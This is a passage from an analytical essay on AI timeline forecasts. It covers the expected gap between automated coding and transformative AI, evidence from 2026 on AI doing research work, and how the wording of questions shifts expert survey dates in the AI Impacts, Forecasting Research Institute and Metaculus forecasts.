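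Most expert work doesn't offer such tests. A manager may not learn for years whether a reorganization was a good idea, and even then the results may have other causes. Greenblatt thinks AI's judgment in such cases is improving much more slowly than its ability to carry out tasks, and that good judgment in one field doesn't currently transfer well to another. This is probably the best reason to expect a long gap, because it applies both to AI research and to the general ability that TED-AI requires.

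Greenblatt himself replies that AI may not need excellent taste to speed up research a lot. Much progress comes from fairly uninteresting work, so an engineer with mediocre taste who worked extremely fast would still be very useful. With moderately better taste, AIs could do months of such work by themselves while people supplied the ideas. This is a good argument that the step to a SAR could be quick, but it is less convincing for the step to TED-AI, which has to match top experts even in fields where judgment is most of the job.

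#### Learning on the job

AI's trouble with learning on the job could also delay TED-AI, even if AI codes very well. Kokotajlo thinks companies might work around this limit, and around AI's need for so much data, by training an AI on the experience of every copy in use, updating it regularly, and letting it keep enormous files of notes. He is generally unimpressed by lists of AI's limits because AI has overcome so many supposed limits in the last ten years.

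The definition of TED-AI also makes this obstacle smaller. With three months and a large company's resources, engineers could train the AI for many kinds of jobs in advance. But they couldn't teach it what a client will say in the fourth month, so it would still need some way to learn from experience.

#### Computing power

Automated researchers still need chips for their experiments. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa assumes that AI never automates all of AI research and that people remain the bottleneck on the remaining tasks. Automating 99% of the tasks therefore has the same effect as having 100 times as many researchers. But under his assumptions, 100 times the labor with the same chips makes research only about 1.6 to 5 times as productive.

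Kwa's model leaves out research taste and deliberately makes several other conservative assumptions. It still gives a median of 2032 for automating 99% of AI research, because computing power and staff keep growing while AI does more of the work. The model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's, which makes it easier to check. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

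However, his range of assumptions gives very different timelines. In the model, going from automating half of AI research to automating 99% takes between about 1,000 and 240 million times as much effective compute. Kwa estimated that effective compute was growing about 13-fold a year in early 2026. If that rate stayed constant, the step would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years. AI's help would speed up the growth, and a shortage of chips or money would slow it.

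Lifland expects investment in computing power and staff to slow within a few years if AGI hasn't arrived, which is one reason his forecasts include some very long waits. But the wait could be shorter if companies turn to research that needs fewer large experiments, or if AI helps design and produce more chips. Allowing for automated hardware research, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project thinks a wait of more than five years between the automated coder and TED-AI is quite unlikely.

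A reader of Greenblatt's post argued that AI might mainly speed up the easy discoveries that become possible whenever companies get more chips. On this view, if people alone would have made the next big advance in 2029, AI might bring it forward to 2028, but if they would have needed until 2035, AI would hardly change the date. This is plausible for AI that mostly writes code, but much less so for a SAR, which by definition has the taste of the best human researchers, the people most likely to make the hard discoveries.

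#### Physical experiments

Some knowledge comes only from growing cells, testing materials or running clinical trials, which take time however clever the experimenter is. This is a weak reason to doubt an early date for TED-AI, because TED-AI only has to match experts at work they can do remotely, and much of what those experts know is already written down. It is a much stronger reason to doubt an early date for ASI, because an AI far better than the best biologists might need results that no laboratory has produced yet.

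Some forecasters who include physical work don't expect it to take much longer. Greenblatt's median for AI that could run mines, factories and construction sites, as well as win wars, is late 2034, close to his median for TED-AI. Cotra's medians are early 2030 for research parity and mid-2032 for a similar milestone in production.

### The evidence from 2026

In December 2025, Kokotajlo expected little new evidence about takeoff in the following year. A fair amount emerged, but nearly all of it concerns AI that still works with people, and much of it comes from companies assessing themselves.

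OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI also said that people still set its research priorities, so the intern lacks much of what distinguishes a SAR from an automated coder. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a year and a half after the intern.

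Anthropic's measure is closer to one of how independently AI works. The company reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic notes that its own models did the rating. Even if people no longer had to spend any time on that 26%, they would complete all of the research and development only about 1.35 times as fast.

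The speed of the increase is more striking than the level, but it's hard to extrapolate. Even under the assumptions that make automation fastest, a share of 1% in February would have grown to only about 2% by August in Kwa's model. But Kwa thought AI could already do between a quarter and half of AI research tasks in January, when Anthropic's figure was still below 1%, so Anthropic's measure evidently has a much stricter threshold. If many projects were just below that threshold, a modest improvement in Claude could have pushed a lot of them over it at once, and the next 26% might take longer.

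*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on whole research projects. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 were given the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers turned out similarly.

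Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and the authors may have preferred their own approach. Still, people outside the AI companies judged the results, and the agents fell short in roughly the ability that would separate an automated coder from a SAR in the AI Futures Project's model. The experiment suggests that in mid-2026, AI's taste was well behind its coding. It can't show how long that gap will last, which depends on how quickly taste improves.

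METR's November report on Anthropic supports a shorter gap between automated coding and AGI. The speedup that Lifland and colleagues inferred from it implies that better AI speeds up research more than they assumed in their August model. But if Tadepalli is right that extra computing power explains part of the speedup, the report is weaker evidence of what AI researchers could achieve with a fixed supply of chips.

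Cunningham and colleagues judge that the feedback loops aren't yet strong enough to sustain themselves, but progress could still be accelerating. In Lifland's median case from December, better AI makes research more productive, but each improvement still takes longer than the last unless the company adds chips or coding gets faster. Such a company would progress rapidly as long as it kept adding chips. From the outside, it would look much like a company whose AI could keep speeding up research without more chips, and the difference would become clear only when the supply of new chips slowed.

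## How the wording of a question changes the forecast date

Suppose a forecaster believes that at the start of 2026 AI can't do 40% of the work people do, and that this share halves every two years. The share falls to 10% in 2030, 1% in late 2036 and 0.1% in 2043, but never reaches zero. Based on this one belief, the forecaster would say that AGI arrives in 2030 if it must be able to do 90% of the work, in 2036 if it must do 99%, in 2043 if it must do 99.9%, and never if it must do all of it. If AGI only has to do most of the work, the forecaster would say that it arrived in 2025.

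A real economy has a finite number of tasks, so machines might eventually do all of them, but the general trend would be a poor way to predict when.

The table shows how the dates change if the forecaster expects faster or slower progress.

| Time for the remaining share to halve | AI does 90% | AI does 99% | AI does 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2028 | 2031 | 2034 |
| 2 years | 2030 | 2036 | 2043 |
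| 4 years | 2034 | 2047 | 2060 |

The dates for 90% and 99.9% are about 7 years apart with the fastest progress and about 27 years apart with the slowest. When Irving compared AGI to the Bay Area, he assumed that definitions matter less when the destination is far away. That is true if the dates for different definitions are always three years apart. Here the gap grows in proportion to the wait, so a person who expects slow progress has just as much reason to specify a percentage.

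One way to avoid this problem is to fix the year and ask what share of the work AI will be able to do by then. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) asked workers how much of their own current job AI would be able to do by 2030. Over half of Anthropic's staff expected that share to be at least 80%, compared with 5% of American workers. These answers don't depend on when AI can do the last few tasks, and people know their own jobs better than they know the whole economy.

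Answers in the same survey also depended heavily on the milestone. Only 5% of workers expected AI to be able to do 80% of their job by 2030, but 39% of American adults expected it to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by then. Both answers can be reasonable, because AI could make one great discovery without being able to do the hundreds of ordinary tasks in a job. But a journalist could make the public sound excited about AI or skeptical of it by choosing which figure to quote.

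### The AI Impacts surveys

The best evidence about wording comes from surveys that give different questions to randomly chosen groups. Katja Grace has led four of these for the research group AI Impacts, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to her account in the group's *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers took part, all of whom had recently published at six leading AI venues.

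Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked another 774 about full automation of labor (FAOL), which arrives when "all occupations are fully automatable". They told both groups to consider only feasibility and to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

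The median forecast was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. The table gives the medians from all four rounds.

| Survey | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

(Some accounts give 2059 for HLMI in 2022. AI Impacts first published that figure, and it became 2060 after small changes to the code and the data cleaning.)

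The figures for December 2024 come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article on the results that AI Impacts published in September 2026. About 10% of the invited researchers replied, leaving 1,580 respondents after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues it drew on. The answers were also more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them, so 2042 is a poor guide to what AI researchers believe now.

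The gap between the columns is odd because the milestones should arrive in the opposite order, or together. An occupation is a collection of tasks, or perhaps one complex task, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. Respondents were randomly assigned one of the two questions and the gap appeared in every round, so it is very unlikely that the FAOL group contained more skeptics by chance. Because each person answered only one question, the gap doesn't show that any individual contradicted himself.

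Despite this, answers to the two questions have changed by fairly similar proportions in recent years. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected wait for HLMI fell 37%, from 38 years to 24, and the expected wait for FAOL fell 35%, from 142 years to 93. By December 2024 they had fallen by another 25% and 20%. Between 2016 and 2022, however, the answers moved in opposite directions, with the wait for HLMI getting seven years shorter and the wait for FAOL 22 years longer. The surveys are therefore decent evidence that researchers came to expect faster progress after 2022, but much weaker evidence of the date they expect.

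Most reports of these surveys quote only the HLMI date. AI Impacts did the same when it announced the 2022 results, although *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) acknowledges that leaving out the FAOL answers biased the headline figure. The HLMI date alone suggests that researchers are confident of seeing human-level AI within a few decades, whereas the FAOL date alone would suggest that they doubt it will come in the lifetime of anyone now working.

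### Why the two dates differ so much

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they list several possibilities in the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Other survey results make some more plausible than others.

Only the HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". This difference is unlikely to explain the FAOL group's later dates, even though that group could allow for wars or other catastrophes. The HLMI group gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047, so its chance for 2037 must lie in between, perhaps around 30%. The FAOL group gave only 10% by 2037. If both groups had the same view of AI, the FAOL group must have thought that a disaster would prevent automation in two out of three of the cases where it would otherwise have happened by 2037. Few people think disaster is that likely within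 14 years, and few respondents probably thought about disasters just because the question didn't tell them to ignore them.

There is also some evidence against another possible explanation, that respondents thought of an occupation as including physical work and a task as purely mental. The tasks in the survey included folding laundry, assembling LEGO and wiring a new house. Grace and colleagues also asked the FAOL group to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. The most common answers were in computing and mathematics (91), followed by science (77), healthcare (56), management (49) and the arts, entertainment and media (39). If respondents had seen robots as the main obstacle, more of them would presumably have named plumbers or roofers.

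A group of AI researchers most often picked computing and mathematics, which is striking because the AI Futures Project expects coding to be automated early. The researchers may have had good reasons, or they may have known how complicated their own work was and underestimated how complicated other people's jobs are.

Some respondents may have read FAOL as a forecast of adoption, despite the instruction not to. Grace and colleagues thought this possible after testing the questions, and the phrase "full automation of labor" does suggest that workers have actually been replaced. This misreading could explain part of the gap. It could explain all of it only if respondents expected employers to keep paying people for about seven decades after machines could do the same work better and more cheaply.

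The most convincing explanation is that people imagine different things when they hear "task" and "occupation", and that the survey's examples reinforced this. The HLMI group first considered a few specific tasks, such as writing a simple Python program, and respondents expected AI to manage nearly all the tasks on the list within ten years. The FAOL group first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. A task sounds short and clearly specified, whereas an occupation such as surgery also involves calming frightened patients, noticing that a colleague is tired and deciding whether to operate at all.

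The answers about particular jobs support this. Respondents gave later dates for surgeons and AI researchers than for any of the 39 listed tasks, so their forecasts had already moved decades later before anyone mentioned full automation. The HLMI answers also suggest that many people didn't take "every task" literally. Respondents thought AI would need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, but only 24 years to do every task. This isn't proof, because mostly different people answered the two questions, and some may have thought that such problems are beyond human workers too.

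Researchers could test the explanation without another survey, because each respondent saw only some of the tasks and AI Impacts has published the anonymized answers. If people who had just thought about proving theorems gave later dates for HLMI than people who had just thought about folding laundry, the examples must have affected what "every task" meant to them. A better test would be to ask the same people both questions and have anyone whose dates were decades apart explain why.

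In the RAND report, Sarma and colleagues make the 69-year gap look less puzzling than it is, because they define HLMI in Müller and Bostrom's older words, which only require machines to match people in most professions. If the 2023 respondents had seen that wording, the gap would be easy to understand, because one group would have been forecasting a milestone that covers most professions and the other a milestone that covers all of them. In the invented example, changing the milestone from most work to 99.9% of it moves the forecast date back by about 18 years, even though the forecaster's view of AI stays the same.

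The mistake also makes the researchers sound more skeptical than they were. They gave even odds that machines would beat people at everything by 2047, so they presumably expected machines to match typical workers in most professions quite a bit sooner. A reader would take 2047 as their forecast for that weaker milestone.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

Forecasts also depend on whether people are asked for a date or a probability. Grace and colleagues gave half of their respondents three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked how many years it would take for the milestone to reach each one. They gave the other half three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and asked for the chance that AI would reach the milestone within each.

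In 2023, respondents who were asked to supply years gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, 17 years away. Among those asked to supply probabilities, the forecast didn't reach 50% until 2057, 34 years away. The published median of 2047 combines both groups. Asking for probabilities also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues don't know which form of the question gives more accurate forecasts.

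One possible reason is that people are reluctant to give a high probability to something dramatic happening within a period that sounds short. A person asked about the next 10 years might say 10% out of caution. If asked instead when the chance will reach 50%, the same person has to name a year, and may pick one in which they can still imagine being alive. Whatever the reason, many respondents evidently aren't just reporting a settled forecast.

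The form of the question matters even more for FAOL because of how Grace and colleagues turned the answers into a date. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. Suppose a respondent gives FAOL a 6% chance within 10 years, 11% within 20 and 25% within 50. A curve through these points reaches 50% after about 120 years. Grace and colleagues' method would turn these answers into a forecast for the 2140s, although the respondent gave no probability for any date more than 50 years away.

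Curves of this type also eventually approach 100%, so they can't represent someone who thinks there is a good chance that machines will never do every job. The 2116 date is therefore best read as a sign that researchers doubted FAOL would come this century. The difference between 2116 and the next survey's 2098 doesn't mean much, since both dates lie beyond the 50 years that half of the respondents considered.

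The table compares the effects of wording with two other differences in the surveys.

| Comparison | Difference in the date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Every occupation or every task (2023) | 69 years |
| Supplying probabilities or supplying years (HLMI, 2023) | 17 years |
| The 2022 or the 2023 survey (HLMI) | 13 years |
| Undergraduate education outside Asia or in Asia (HLMI, 2023) | 11 years |

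ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but the HLMI forecast changed less between those surveys than it does when the question asks for a probability instead of a year.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and skilled forecasters between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The panel's median forecast for AGI was 2050. That date depends on a demanding definition of AGI, which covers every mainly non-physical occupation, and on most panelists agreeing before 2100 that AI has met it.

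The same experts gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would be able to complete eight-hour tasks with an 80% success rate. One panel can therefore be cited for human-level AI in 2030 or in 2050. The two forecasts are compatible because an AI that fails one day-long assignment in five would still need a lot of supervision, and a single occupation that is hard to automate is enough to delay AGI under the institute's definition.

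The shorter forecast may already look too cautious. By late 2026, estimates from METR's chart put the 80% time horizon at six to nine hours, so AI may have reached the milestone on well-specified software tasks about four years earlier than the panel forecast. If the panel was too cautious about coding, it may also be too cautious about AGI. This is only moderate evidence, because AI does much worse on real assignments than on METR's tasks, and AGI requires far more than coding.

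Definitions can't explain every difference between the panel and the AI Impacts surveys. HLMI should come later than the panel's AGI, because it includes physical work and has a stricter cost limit. But the AI researchers' median for HLMI was 2042, eight years before the panel's median for AGI. Either the two groups disagree about AI, or the way they answered affected their dates more than the definitions did.

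The requirement that panelists agree probably accounts for some of those years. If AI met the definition in 2040 but experts argued for five years about whether a few occupations counted, the correct forecast would be 2045. Such a delay seems likely, given the arguments about GPT-6 Astra.

A looser definition gives a much earlier date. The publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, according to the Romanian article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (Playtech, 2026). Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. About 22% of the researchers said AGI already existed, another 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five. The middle respondent therefore expected AGI around 2030, two decades before the panel's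 median.

The poll is small, and Astra came out after the panel's survey, so wording isn't the only difference. Almost 6% of the researchers also said superintelligence already existed, which suggests that some of them read the definitions very loosely. Even so, under the institute's rule, the 22% who believe AGI is here would not count until they became a majority.

#### A criticism of the institute's method

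A critic raised a related problem in an online exchange about one of the institute's surveys. The survey described three scenarios for AI by the end of 2030, ranging from slow to rapid progress. Respondents predicted how many of them would later say each scenario was the closest to what had happened.

The critic imagined a respondent who sees a 51% chance of unmistakably rapid progress and a 49% chance of almost none. This person might answer 100%, because everyone would agree that progress was rapid in the most likely outcome, or 51%, because that is the probability of that outcome. People reading the results could not tell that both answers express the same belief.

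The critic also thought that people reading the same scenario pictured very different AIs. Some might take its examples, such as writing a good novel or loading a dishwasher, as a complete list of what the AI can do, while others might take them as samples from thousands of abilities. People might also disagree about whether an AI that writes a dull, incoherent novel has written a novel at all.

One of the survey's authors agreed that wording effects matter in general. Another participant, as the critic understood him, thought the answers showed that this question's wording had no large effect. That is a poor defense, because nobody can detect a wording effect from a single version of a question. If Grace and colleagues had asked only about HLMI, they would not have known that asking about occupations moved the date by seven decades.

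The institute's AGI question avoids the first problem. The panelists estimate the chance that more than half of them will agree, which is a yes-or-no event, so someone who thinks it 51% likely should answer 51%. Panelists may still interpret the definition differently. The institute could find out how much this matters by giving a random half of the panel a slightly different definition, as AI Impacts does.

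Better wording wouldn't remove all the disagreement, though. In 2025 the institute asked its panel for the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts put it at 81% and another quarter at 30%. There is little doubt about what counts as solving one of these problems, so most of that difference must come from different views of AI.

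### Two questions on Metaculus

The forecasting site Metaculus settles its AGI questions with lists of tests. Each of its two best-known questions requires a single system to pass every test on its list. The table summarizes the criteria.

| | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A text-based Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine |
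| Exams | 90% on a set of puzzles about what pronouns refer to, and the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics | At least 75% in every subject of a large multiple-choice exam, and 90% on average |
| Other mental skills | Exploring every room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Solving 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems |
| Physical work | None | Assembling a complicated model car from instructions |
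| Median forecast in July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The medians are only four years apart, although one question requires a robot and a program on a laptop could satisfy the other. Neither question requires an AI to do a person's job. Sarma and colleagues note that Metaculus's criteria are less demanding than many common definitions of AGI, and this is surely true of most of the tests in the table.

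The weaker question's median moved from 2027 to 2028 even though AI was improving quickly. Forecasters probably didn't conclude that AI was further from general ability, because the stronger question's median should then have moved later too. Instead, according to Sarma and colleagues, it fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, and by July it was slightly earlier.

A better explanation is that some of the remaining obstacles have little to do with ability. The Loebner Prize contest last took place in 2019, so somebody would have to set up a similar one. Today's chatbots could probably fool many judges, but companies train them to say that they are AIs. The SAT test requires an AI to have seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training, but companies train their models on much of the internet, which contains far more. A company would have to build or adapt a model specifically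 to settle the question, and it would gain almost nothing by doing so.

A forecast date can also move later simply because time passes, without the forecaster becoming more pessimistic. Suppose a forecaster thinks that someone is equally likely to complete the tests in any given month, and that there is a 50% chance it will happen within two years. If a year passes and nobody has done it, the forecaster has no reason to change the two-year estimate, so the median date moves a year later.

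This is a general weakness of checkable milestones. The people who wrote the criteria chose tests that looked like good signs of general intelligence at the time. Since then AI has become extremely good at mathematics and programming, and the forecast now depends partly on whether anyone will bother to run an old test. The move from 2027 to 2028 is not evidence that progress was slowing.

### What a forecast assumes

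Two people can agree on the milestone and on how to word the question and still give different dates because they assume different things about the world. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast when AI will reach each milestone if progress is as fast as technically feasible. The forecasters think this is more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are.

The assumption can make a large difference. Brendan Halstead's August forecast gave the automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. Suppose a reader accepts these figures but sees a 30% chance that governments or companies will hold AI back until after 2035. The reader's probability of an automated coder is then 42% (0.7 × 0.6) by January 2030 and 56% (0.7 × 0.8) by January 2035. It reaches 50% around the end of 2032, at least three years after Halstead's median.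 If the reader puts the chance of a slowdown at 40%, the probability by January 2035 is only 48%, so the median moves beyond 2035.

Everyone in this example agrees about the technology. The calculation is too simple, though, because slowdowns and fast progress probably go together. Politicians are more likely to restrict AI if it alarms them, and fast progress will alarm them sooner. A slowdown would therefore mostly remove the early arrival dates, so the reader's probability for January 2030 should be somewhat below 42%.

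The new condition also makes the group's forecasts harder to compare over time. A forecaster who allowed for slowdowns in April but not in August would have moved his date earlier without learning anything new about AI. This may explain part of the small change between the two updates.

Which forecast is more useful depends on who is asking. A government deciding whether to slow AI down should want to know what will happen if it doesn't. A forecast that included the government's likely decision would be circular, and might reassure officials with a date that was late only because the forecaster expected them to act. But a school system planning its courses for 2035 can't control what governments do about AI, so it needs a forecast that takes slowdowns into account.

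The AI Impacts surveys set the same condition less precisely. They asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption, but left them to decide whether a ban on training larger models would count. Someone who thought a ban likely and counted it as a disruption would give an earlier date than someone who thought it equally likely but didn't count it.

A conditional forecast is also easier to excuse when it fails. If 2028 ends without an automated coder, the AI Futures Project could reasonably say that a slowdown had occurred, and the forecast could not then be used to judge how well the group predicts. Companies always hold back a little, for instance by testing a model for a few weeks before using it, so progress is never quite as fast as is technically feasible. To make the forecast checkable, the group would have to say in advance what counts as a slowdown,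 such as a legal limit on computing power or a pause in training that lasts more than three months.
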